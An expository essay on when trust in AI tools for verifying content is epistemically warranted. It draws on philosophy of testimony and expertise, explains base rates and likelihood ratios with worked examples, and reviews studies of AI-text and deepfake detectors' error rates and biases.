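# When people rely on AI to verify reality, what trust is epistemically warranted

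## Reliance, testimony, instruments and experts: the ideas and numbers needed

Content verification means establishing whether a text, picture, recording or claim is what it appears to be. Journalists, courts and scholars have long done this by tracing where an item came from, comparing it with other records and questioning people who were there. Since generative AI made convincing fakes easy to make, many people also use software. This may be a *detector*, a program that estimates whether AI made or altered an item, or an *assistant*, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language, including questions about what is genuine. Whether anyone ought to believe the answers is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Epistemologists have mostly studied older sources, such as witnesses, measuring devices and doctors, but much of what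 they found also applies to AI.

Suppose a woman sees a clip on her phone in which a minister announces a resignation. She gives the clip to an AI assistant and asks whether it is real. The assistant replies that the clip is genuine, and she believes the answer. She has not examined the footage, does not know how the assistant reached its answer, and could not follow the method if someone explained it to her. What could justify her belief?

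Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings have served as a check on what people say. Richard Nixon spent months denying any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks such exposures matter less than the reason people have to speak carefully when they know that a recording may exist. For the woman with the clip, the check runs the other way, because she has a recording and needs testimony about whether it is genuine.

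### Relying and trusting

To rely on a source is to act or believe on the supposition that its output is correct. Trust usually suggests something more, which Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) identifies as reliance on another's good will. Baier gives the example of a shopper who keeps buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because there is nowhere else to go. The shopper may rely on fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners, without relying on their good will. When reliance without trust fails, we may be disappointed, but nobody has let us down. For example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and might have been disappointed in this way if he had slept in one day.

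The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports two objections to the good-will condition: that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Most philosophers still agree that trust is reliance plus some further ingredient. Reliance on an alarm clock lacks that ingredient, so an owner whose clock fails to ring is disappointed but not betrayed.

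Is an AI system more like the clock or the neighbour? Alvarado, in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, describes Mark Ryan's view that people can only rely on AI, because trust, unlike reliance, assumes something about motives. Alvarado allows one kind of trust, which he calls epistemic trust, in something strictly as a provider of information. He leaves open whether AI deserves it. For the woman with the clip, it matters little whether we call it trust or reliance. She wants to know whether the assistant is accurate, and an accurate machine would serve her well even if it had no good will.

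We can speak of trusting a machine if we use "trust" to mean a kind of reliance. *Warranted trust* is reliance that is backed by good reason to think the source is accurate on this kind of question, and that would stop if there were signs it wasn't. *Blind trust* is reliance that would be the same whether or not the source was accurate. A person can rely on a source without checking it and still not trust it blindly. For example, someone who boards a train without inspecting the brakes may have excellent reasons to think the train is safe, and would get off if they smelled smoke.

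A belief can be true and still lack warrant. If a program answers "real" to every clip, users who trust it will hold a true belief whenever the clip happens to be genuine, but they will have no better reason for it than they had before they asked. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) make a related point in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* about research on AI users, which often counts reliance as appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This measure treats a user who accepts a correct output after looking at the evidence the same as one who accepts it because the screen's design invited agreement. Conversely, good evidence sometimes supports trusting a source that is in fact unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy.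 Someone relying on AI would like both, but can judge only by the evidence available.

### Taking someone's word

In philosophy, testimony is one person telling another that something is so, where the hearer takes the telling as a reason to believe it. Pigden's *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* observes that without testimony, people would not know their own parentage or dates of birth. Philosophers have long disputed what a hearer must have before believing testimony.

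Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that the only thing connecting a report with a fact is our experience that the two usually go together, so testimony deserves exactly the confidence that its record supports. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give a fair degree of assurance. He thought confidence should be lower when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

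Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces the justification of testimony to perception, memory and inference. Its *global* form requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains why few have been able to defend this form. One problem is *epistemic circularity*, the use of a source, directly or indirectly, to establish that the same source is reliable. If I check Alice by asking Bill, Bill by asking Carly, and Carly by asking Alice, I am relying on Alice to establish her own reliability. Another problem is that testimony has no single, general reliability, because accuracy varies by subject. Friends speak accurately about the music they like but much less accurately about politics.

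*Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) concedes that the global project of justifying our reliance on testimony as a whole is hopeless, since every child acquires language and a picture of the world by simply believing people. Fricker defends a *local* requirement that a hearer have, or be able to get, independent evidence that this speaker is trustworthy with respect to this utterance. As a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about a matter if, were they to assert it on this occasion, it would be so. The evidence must be about the speaker. If I already know that it is raining and you tell me so, I can call your statement true, but I have learned nothing about the rain from you. Fricker does allow that many reports, each confirmed independently, add up to a track record, which then supports the next report. A user who comes to think well of an assistant because it agreed with a hunch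 has no such track record, because a hunch does not confirm what the assistant said.

The rival position starts from Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes passages from 1764 in which Reid holds that nature gave people two matching dispositions, to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. He thought even great liars speak the truth a hundred times for each lie. C. A. J. Coady revived the position in 1992. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* summarises his case that testimony is an irreducible source of knowledge, much on a par with perception and memory. On this view, "Jones told me" is as proper an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw it", and a hearer may believe by default, without first having evidence that the speaker is reliable.

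The default has limits, which philosophers describe using the term *defeater*, meaning information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Rini distinguishes evidence against a claim from evidence that the speaker is unreliable. If someone tells me a shop is open and I then find it dark and locked, I have evidence against the claim. If I learn instead that the person has not been in town for a year, I have evidence that they are unreliable, but the shop may still be open.

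Each side says the other gets ordinary cases wrong. Critics of Fricker point to the traveller in a new country who asks a stranger for directions and seems justified in following them, despite knowing next to nothing about the stranger. They also point to three-year-olds, who can hardly have gathered evidence about their parents, and to psychological research suggesting that people are poor at telling when a speaker is lying. If this research is right, the monitoring Fricker asks for is much less useful than it sounds. Critics of Reid and Coady reply that a reader may have no reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website and still be foolish to believe what the blogger says. Fricker calls the default "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Some philosophers take positions in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions defenders of the default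 who want the hearer at least to watch for defeaters, and hybrid views on which the hearer needs some modest reason to believe and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

The two camps are closer on a machine's answers than they appear. Reid's default trust rests on the claim that people tend to tell the truth unless something tempts them not to. Hume names similar qualities, including shame at being caught in a falsehood, and Rini adds fear for one's reputation. None of this applies to software without further argument, and it is disputed whether a chatbot can testify at all. Anyone who extends the default to an assistant must therefore say what replaces honesty and shame. The obvious candidate is evidence that the assistant answers this kind of question correctly, which Hume and Fricker already required.

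### Reading an instrument

People form beliefs from thermometers with good warrant, even though a thermometer doesn't tell anyone anything in Reid's sense. Alvarado, drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, places telescopes and microscopes among the devices that extend our capacity to know, as a bulldozer extends our capacity to dig. Belief in a reading is justified partly by testing the instrument where the right answer is available by other means, such as by checking a thermometer in melting ice and in boiling water.

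Testing warrants trust in a device only under the conditions tested. Knowing how the device works can extend that warrant to other conditions and show where it ends. Mercury expands with heat at a steady rate, so a mercury thermometer that reads correctly at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius will also read correctly at 60, even if nobody has tested it there. Anyone who knows that mercury freezes at about minus 39 degrees also knows, without a test, that the thermometer is useless below that temperature. The general danger is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the items on which people built or tested a device and the items on which they now use it. People can often anticipate the shift if they have a good theory of the device, but otherwise they can do little except test again on the new items.

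Instruments also lack most of the signs that expose a bad witness, such as hesitation, self-contradiction under questioning or an interest in the outcome. A broken thermometer's reading looks as clear as a correct one. Hume's list of suspicious circumstances is therefore of little help, and the user depends more on what others have already found out about the device.

Detectors fairly clearly belong with instruments. Assistants are harder to classify. An assistant's reply reads like testimony, but it may rest on the output of a detector the assistant ran, and users often consult assistants as they would a specialist.

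### Deferring to an expert

Suppose that the woman could not follow the method behind the reply. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, imagines an expert, A, who has good evidence for a proposition, and a layperson, B, who has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it. He argues that B can still rationally believe the proposition, as long as B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. He therefore considers it bad advice to tell laypeople to withhold belief, or to study the subject until they can judge for themselves.

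Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to require people to have the evidence for their beliefs themselves. People in any complex culture collectively know far more than one person could check. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Hardwig himself believes relativity physics, though he never mastered freshman calculus and cannot read the work that supports the theory. A person who insisted on never relying on others would end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs.

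Hardwig draws the odd conclusion that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the proposition itself. His reason is that the case for the proposition is no stronger after B finds out about A than it was before. One could object that if doctors who diagnose measles are usually right, a doctor's diagnosis is surely some evidence of measles for the patient. Hardwig anticipates this objection and says that most of his argument survives it, because B's reasons still depend on A's, and the chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

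This requirement has practical consequences when the authority is a program. The woman's belief is not at fault because she can't follow the detector's method, but she does need good reason to think that adequate evidence supports its verdict. For a detector, that evidence comes from people who tested it on items whose origin they knew. If nobody did, or if the items were quite unlike her clip, there is no adequate evidence for her to rely on.

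Hardwig also admits that laypeople can spot the more obvious quacks but generally cannot tell whether a doctor is competent without knowing what doctors know. Asking other doctors helps, but the layperson then depends on those doctors too. If a person has no way of finding out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible". Hardwig does not claim to solve the hard practical problem of how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree.

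### How much a verdict should move a belief

For Hume, Fricker and Hardwig, warrant depends on how well a source answers questions of a given kind. We can state this exactly for a test with two outcomes. For example, a blood test might screen for a disease that affects 1 in 100 of the people who take it. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of those who are ill and 5 percent of those who are well.

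| Term | For a detector | In the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of AI-made items in the population being checked, before any test | 1% |
| Sensitivity | Share of AI-made items that the detector catches | 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of genuine items that the detector flags as AI-made | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable a result is if the item is AI-made than if it is genuine | 90 ÷ 5 = 18 for a positive |
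| Positive predictive value | Probability that a flagged item really is AI-made | about 15% |

The last figure surprises most people at first. Of 10,000 people who take the test, 100 are ill, and 90 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 who are well, 5 percent, or 495, also test positive. So only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct. This happens even though the test is not a bad one, because there are so many more healthy people that 5 percent of them is more people than 90 percent of the ill.

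Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is so with the probability that it is not. The prior odds, before the test, are 1 to 99 here. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 2 in 13, about 15 percent. At a clinic where 1 in 5 patients has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 4, the same test gives posterior odds of 18 to 4, and about 82 percent of patients who test positive are ill. A person who knows only that the test "catches 90 percent" cannot work out how likely illness is after a positive result, and neither can a person who knows the likelihood ratio but has no idea of the base rate.

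A negative result has its own likelihood ratio. Ten percent of ill people and 95 percent of well people test negative, so the ratio is about 0.105, and a negative result lowers the chance of illness in the screened population from 1 percent to roughly 0.1 percent. The positive and negative ratios can differ greatly in strength. Suppose a detector catches 30 percent of AI-made clips and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is AI-made by 30, while the absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.7, which barely changes them. The woman received the answer "genuine", so she needs the ratio for that answer. For the program that answers "real" to everything, the ratio is exactly 1, so its answer does not change the odds.

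Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is *calibrated* if it matches actual frequencies, so that 90 percent of the items scored 0.9 are AI-made. Calibration holds for a particular population. If a detector is calibrated on a collection that is half AI-made, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 1 item in 100 is AI-made, and the items are otherwise similar, the same score gives odds of 9 to 99 that an item is AI-made, or a probability of about 8 percent.

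Hume reasoned in much this way without the formula. Told that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the witness is deceived or deceiving, and he rejects the less probable. In modern terms, he compares the prior odds of the event with the witness's chance of error, though his own method was to subtract the contrary cases from the favourable ones. The formula also makes the two sorts of defeater more precise. Evidence that a source is unreliable moves its likelihood ratio towards 1, while evidence against the thing reported leaves that ratio unchanged and lowers the odds separately.

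The likelihood ratio in the formula has to come from tests on items like the one in question, and the prior odds have to come from knowledge of how often such items are fake. When a clip arrives on a phone from an unknown account, there may be no good figure for either.

### Three questions inside "is it real?"

People who ask whether an item is real may want to know whether AI made or altered it, whether it is deceptive, or whether the claim it supports is true. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

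In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a video in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. According to Rini, the video was a deepfake, a recording fabricated with machine learning. The party later said it had meant to provoke a conversation, not to fool anyone, though some commenters seem to have taken the speech as real. Although AI made the video, whether it was deceptive depends on how the party presented it and what viewers could be expected to understand, so analyzing the pixels can't settle the question. An unaltered video can also mislead people, for example if footage of a flood ten years ago has a caption saying it happened this morning.

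People can also draw false conclusions from a genuine recording. Rini mentions Abraham Zapruder's 1963 film of the Kennedy assassination. According to one journalist's theory, investigators assumed that the film covered the whole shooting, when the first shot had come before Zapruder switched on his camera. On this theory, they tried to fit three shots into too short a time, which produced inconsistencies that conspiracy theorists quickly took up. Conversely, content made or edited with AI can be accurate. A press officer may use an AI assistant to draft a notice that contains no errors, and a photographer may use AI to remove noise from a picture that shows an event as it happened.

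Detectors test only whether AI was used, and their false-positive rates and likelihood ratios apply only to that question. To infer "this is false" from "AI wrote this", a reader also needs the premise that AI-made items in this population are more often false than the rest. An assistant will answer any of the three questions, often in a single sentence and without saying which one it has answered. If the woman's assistant meant only that it found no trace of AI in the clip, the minister may still be in office, and the resignation may be several years old.

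## Software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text

Some editors, teachers and employers use detectors to check whether the person who sent them a text also wrote it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client hired someone else, but told NPR that she chose based on experience and fit and that the flags were not decisive. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her prose will look more human.

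The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had become widely available. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had to stop taking submissions temporarily. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. The Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers' rights, compares the atmosphere detectors have created to a witch hunt.

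Nobody can settle McGraw's case from the outside. What the client was entitled to believe when she saw the flags depends on how detectors work and how often they are wrong about writing like McGraw's.

### How the detectors work

Older detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. A detector can run an essay through such a model and note the probability of each word that the writer actually used. The usual summary figure is *perplexity*:

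perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each word in turn. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their prose tends to have low perplexity. Some detectors also use *burstiness*, how much the predictability varies over the text. Others compare the probabilities that two models give the same words.

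People can write predictable prose too. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that language models also tend to give high probabilities to text from their training data. That could explain why one detector reported 98.7 percent confidence that a machine had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. McGraw's sample was unpublished, so it would not have been in the training data.

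Most newer detectors are classifiers. Their developers train a program on many human and AI texts to tell the two apart, without deciding in advance which features it should use. According to the research group Epoch AI, the detector Pangram works this way and doesn't use perplexity, while its competitor GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's makers say they have brought false positives close to zero by "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the classifier gets wrong and retraining it on them.

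Neither kind of detector can show its evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts these detectors with plagiarism software, which can point to the source a student copied. A teacher can then compare the two passages and judge for herself. A teacher who has only a detector's flag has to rely on other people's tests of the detector.

Better engineering can reduce the errors but may not be able to remove them. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that knows exactly how probable every possible essay is if a person writes it and if an AI does. The best it can do is name the more probable source. If the two sources are equally common, its average error is

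lowest average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if people and AI produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. Getting the average error down to 5 percent requires a TV of at least 0.9. A longer text may contain more evidence and allow a lower error, while paraphrasing AI text can bring the two sets of probabilities closer and raise the error.

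Schnell adds that human writing has no single set of probabilities. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language write differently, so an error rate measured on one kind of writer may not hold for the others.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of AI-written essays and 5 percent of human-written ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 human-written essays. Of these 590 flags, 95 are correct, or about 16 percent. If half of the 10,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector produces 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of its flags are correct. In both cases the likelihood ratio of a flag is 19, meaning that the detector is 19 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human-written one.

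Current detectors do better than this. Epoch AI tested three of them, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages that bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 passages as AI-written, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Epoch also had three leading AI models write passages of the same length, about 500 words. The detectors caught nearly all of these when the prompt was a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. They missed 10 to 18 percent overall, and about a quarter of the scientific passages, when the models were given five passages by a real author and told to imitate the style.

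Originality.ai's measured false-positive rate was 3.8 percent, and it missed only 1 of the 297 plainly prompted AI passages. If 100 of 10,000 essays were written by AI, it would flag about 100 essays correctly and 380 wrongly, so only 21 percent of its flags would be correct. But 16 of its 19 errors were on fiction, where its false-positive rate was almost 10 percent. For an editor of short stories with the same share of AI-written work, only about 9 percent of flags would be correct.

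For Pangram this calculation gives 100 percent, because it made no errors on human text, but that figure is too high. If its true false-positive rate were 0.6 percent, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 495 passages. At that rate it would wrongly flag 59 of the 9,900 human-written essays. If it also caught 90 of the 100 AI-written essays, the same share as it caught of the imitations, a flag would be right 60 percent of the time. So, at least where AI-written essays are rare, Epoch's test can't settle whether one should believe a flag from Pangram slightly more often than not or nearly always, and only a larger sample can narrow that range.

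### Why "98% AI" need not mean a 98 percent chance

Many detectors report a percentage, and most readers will take "98% AI" to mean a 98 percent chance that AI wrote the text. Schnell points out that it could instead be the share of sentences that look AI-written, a rank within a reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Even a calibrated score depends on the base rate. If the makers calibrated the detector on a collection in which half the texts were AI-written, a score of 98 percent means about a 33 percent chance that AI wrote the essay in a class where 1 essay in 100 is AI-written.

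Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, looked for the score at which each detector best separated human from AI text. Pangram's best cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. The exact figures are partly arbitrary, because many cut-offs work equally well when a detector separates two groups perfectly. Still, someone who took a score of 0.02 on a restaurant review to mean that it was almost certainly human could easily be wrong.

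Open-source detectors vary even more. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces benchmark results for several of them with the cut-off set at 0.5. Binoculars flagged practically none of the human-written texts as AI-written, while GLTR flagged 99 percent of them.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

The best evidence in favour of detectors comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five short essays. Applicants in the first three years, 2020 to 2022, wrote before ChatGPT came out or within a day of its release, so almost any flag on their essays must be false. The essays were also unpublished, so the detectors' makers are unlikely to have trained on them, which is an advantage over the public collections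 that most tests use.

Both GPTZero and Pangram can answer "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero adds how confident it is. The false-positive rate depends heavily on which answers one treats as a flag:

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
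| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written and a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,900 human-written essays. If it also catches 90 of the AI-written essays, 90 percent of its flags are right. But if the reader counts "mixed" results as flags too, and the false-positive rate is 1.6 percent, there are about 158 false flags. Pangram caught 94 percent of Epoch's imitations when "mixed" results were counted. At that detection rate, about 37 percent of flags would be right.

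AI-written essays were not rare in this programme by 2025, when GPTZero flagged 29 percent of the essays with high confidence. That year, 56 percent of applicants had at least one flagged essay, although the programme forbade using AI. If the false-positive rate was still no higher than 0.3 percent, at most about 1 flag in 100 was wrong. That rate may have risen, for instance if people who read a lot of AI prose have begun to write like it.

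The right-hand column matters most to the people whose work is checked. An applicant who submits five essays could be falsely flagged on any of them. If errors are independent and each essay has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, a student who submits fifty essays over a degree has about a 5 percent chance of at least one.

Jabarian and Imas also found low error rates, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the human passages as AI-written in every genre, and GPTZero at most 2.4 percent. An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of a much earlier AI model, flagged between 31 and 78 percent. These figures make all the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same passages.

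### What counts as written by AI

A second study from 2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues), seems to point the other way. The researchers took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the article, and a new abstract written from the article. Then they ran everything through Pangram and GPTZero with the cut-off at 0.5.

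Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, which agrees with the admissions study. But both flagged many of the rewrites based on the abstract alone. Pangram flagged 64 percent of these for the older abstracts and 80 percent for the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. Karr and colleagues treat these rewrites as light editing of the sort that many universities allow, and conclude that detectors punish honest writers who only wanted help with their English.

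However, the prompt asked for more than help with grammar. It told the model to rewrite the abstract to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Isley and colleagues describe GPTZero's "AI" category as including human text that AI has rewritten. By that definition, the flags are correct, and GPTZero's mistake was to miss more than half of these abstracts. A university might prefer to define the author as whoever did the research and made the argument, in which case the same flags are false. Karr and colleagues recognise that their figure can be read either way.

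This also affects their finding that no cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps every kind of error low. They want the detector not to flag light rewrites, but they also count every AI rewrite it fails to flag as an error, including the light ones. Light rewrites make up a third of the AI texts, so a detector that flagged none of them would miss at least a third of the AI texts, and no detector could do well on both measures. The result does show that changing the cut-off within this range hardly helps. Pangram flagged 85 percent of the light rewrites of recent abstracts at 0.4 and 80 percent at 0.6, so a university that allows polishing couldn't keep most polished texts from being flagged by choosing a slightly more lenient cut-off.

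*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) also finds that detectors can mistake reviews of mixed authorship for fully AI-generated ones. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin's detector. The results suggested that it may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. The software is improving in this respect, and *MixDetect* (2026) presents a method for estimating which words in a text AI has edited, though even identifying those words perfectly wouldn't show who had the ideas.

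In Schnell's own paper, for example, Schnell chose the question and the direction of the argument, while a chatbot suggested the connection to statistical decision theory and drafted parts of the early versions. Schnell then rewrote most of the sections and used a chatbot again to edit some of them. Readers know this because Schnell describes it in the paper. I doubt that labeling the result "AI" or "human" would be useful, and "mixed" would not be much more informative.

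Karr and colleagues also report that Pangram flagged 15 percent of the unaltered recent abstracts, and GPTZero 9 percent. These may or may not be errors, since the researchers could have used AI to write them. Pangram's rate was 27 percent in theology and 2 percent in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link such differences to style, because abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tend to score higher. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so style is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Perhaps theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or perhaps Pangram's makers trained it on some of the older abstracts. *Trusting AI to detect AI* reports the opposite pattern, with detectors biased against scientific and technical writing, so it would be unwise to assume that any discipline is always at greater risk.

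### Writers whose English is predictable

The best-known evidence against detectors dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and only 2 essays were flagged by none. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that describes the experiment, adds that the same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

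The detectors appear to have flagged the TOEFL essays because their prose was predictable, or low in perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of these essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 12 percent. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

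Later tests of other detectors have mostly found less bias against non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. According to Schnell, Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers in its own detector only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

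Some detectors still have this problem. Li and Wan tested nine open-source detectors on essays by more than 2,500 university students, mostly in Asia, and on AI imitations of those essays. The accuracy of nearly all the detectors varied with the writers' level of English. Li and Wan measured accuracy on human and AI texts together, so their results don't show how often the detectors would falsely accuse human writers. Some groups have been studied much less than language learners. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. A detector with a low average rate of false accusations can still have a high rate for people who write in a particular style.

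### An inquiry or a finding of guilt

The strongest case for detectors is that people who don't use them still suspect texts of being AI-written, and are much less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero had given that label to 68 percent of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. Because the sample was evenly split, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with several hundred for a good detector. The comparison favours GPTZero because it treats GPTZero's own labels as correct, but GPTZero's record on the older essays makes it reasonable to trust most of those labels.

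The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality, the marks depended on whether the officer thought an essay was AI-written, and GPTZero's classification made no measurable difference. So if a university bans detectors, students whose style readers mistake for AI may still lose marks, and nobody will know how often this happens. With a detector, the university can measure the errors and set a limit on them. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide what false-positive rate they can accept, then choose the cut-off to match. When the two researchers set the limit at 0.5 percent, only Pangram met it and still caught most of the AI text.

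Even if these numbers are accurate, one objection to detectors is that people who want to cheat can often avoid being caught. Karr and colleagues put their AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to get it past detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96 percent of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so the result depends on which detector and humanizer are used. If nearly all humanized text gets through, an unflagged text is no evidence that its writer is honest, and the penalties fall mainly on people who didn't try to hide their use of AI.

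Another objection is that the evidence dates quickly. The tests by Isley, Karr and Epoch used versions 3.1 to 3.3 of Pangram. According to *Pangram 4 alternatives*, a software company's blog post (Kira, 2026), Pangram released version 4 in July 2026 with a claimed false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent on long English texts, which no outsider had yet tested. The new version may well be better, but the published tests can't establish that.

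The most serious objection is that even a correct flag falls well short of showing that someone broke a rule. Schnell separates four claims, each inferred from the one before: the text resembles AI writing, an AI probably produced the wording, this person used AI, and this person used it in a way that the rules forbade. A detector can provide evidence for the first two. The last two require knowledge of the person and the rules, which a detector doesn't provide.

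I think a flag from a detector is a good reason to look further if others have tested the detector well on that kind of text. How good a reason it is depends on the base rate of AI-written texts. If flags are right 16 percent of the time, about five out of six inquiries will trouble an innocent writer, and it may be better not to inquire. If they are right 90 percent of the time, an inquiry seems fair, provided it doesn't presume guilt. McGraw's client had flags from several detectors, but the additional flags are weaker evidence if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

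The inquiry should look for evidence beyond the wording of the text. A denial is weak evidence, because guilty and innocent writers both tend to deny using AI. Drafts, notes and editing history are stronger evidence, since someone who pasted in a finished essay will find them harder, though not impossible, to produce. A teacher can also ask the student to explain the argument or apply it to a new example. Schnell observes that a detector has only the finished text, whereas someone who talks to the writer can keep asking questions until the answers are informative. This evidence is fallible too, since a student may understand an essay that AI wrote, or freeze when questioned about one that AI didn't write. But a teacher who would drop the suspicion after seeing convincing drafts is not trusting the detector blindly.

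A flag alone doesn't justify a finding of guilt. Even if 99 percent of flags were right, a university that punished everyone its detector flagged would punish 1 person who hadn't used AI for every 99 who had, and it would have no way of telling which one. Some of the 99 would have used AI within the rules. A university or publisher should hear from the writer before punishing anyone, even if it doesn't apply a court's standard of proof.

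Clarke advises editors that "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." This protects the writer's reputation, and a magazine has no duty to print anyone's story. But a writer who receives a plain rejection doesn't learn that a detector was involved, so they can't respond by sending their drafts. McGraw's client at least told her about the flags. She assured the client that the work was her own, then let the matter drop because the job was minor.

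## Deepfake detectors tested on forgeries they were not trained on

Detectors for pictures and videos, like those for text, can be very accurate on one kind of material and nearly useless on another. Developers train them on collections of known forgeries, and researchers have often tested them on similar collections, mostly of swapped or manipulated faces. Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues made a harder test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from images, audio and video that circulated on social media in 2024. Miyachi and Uys (2026) report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that open-source detectors that had done well in academic tests lost 45 to 50 percent of their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

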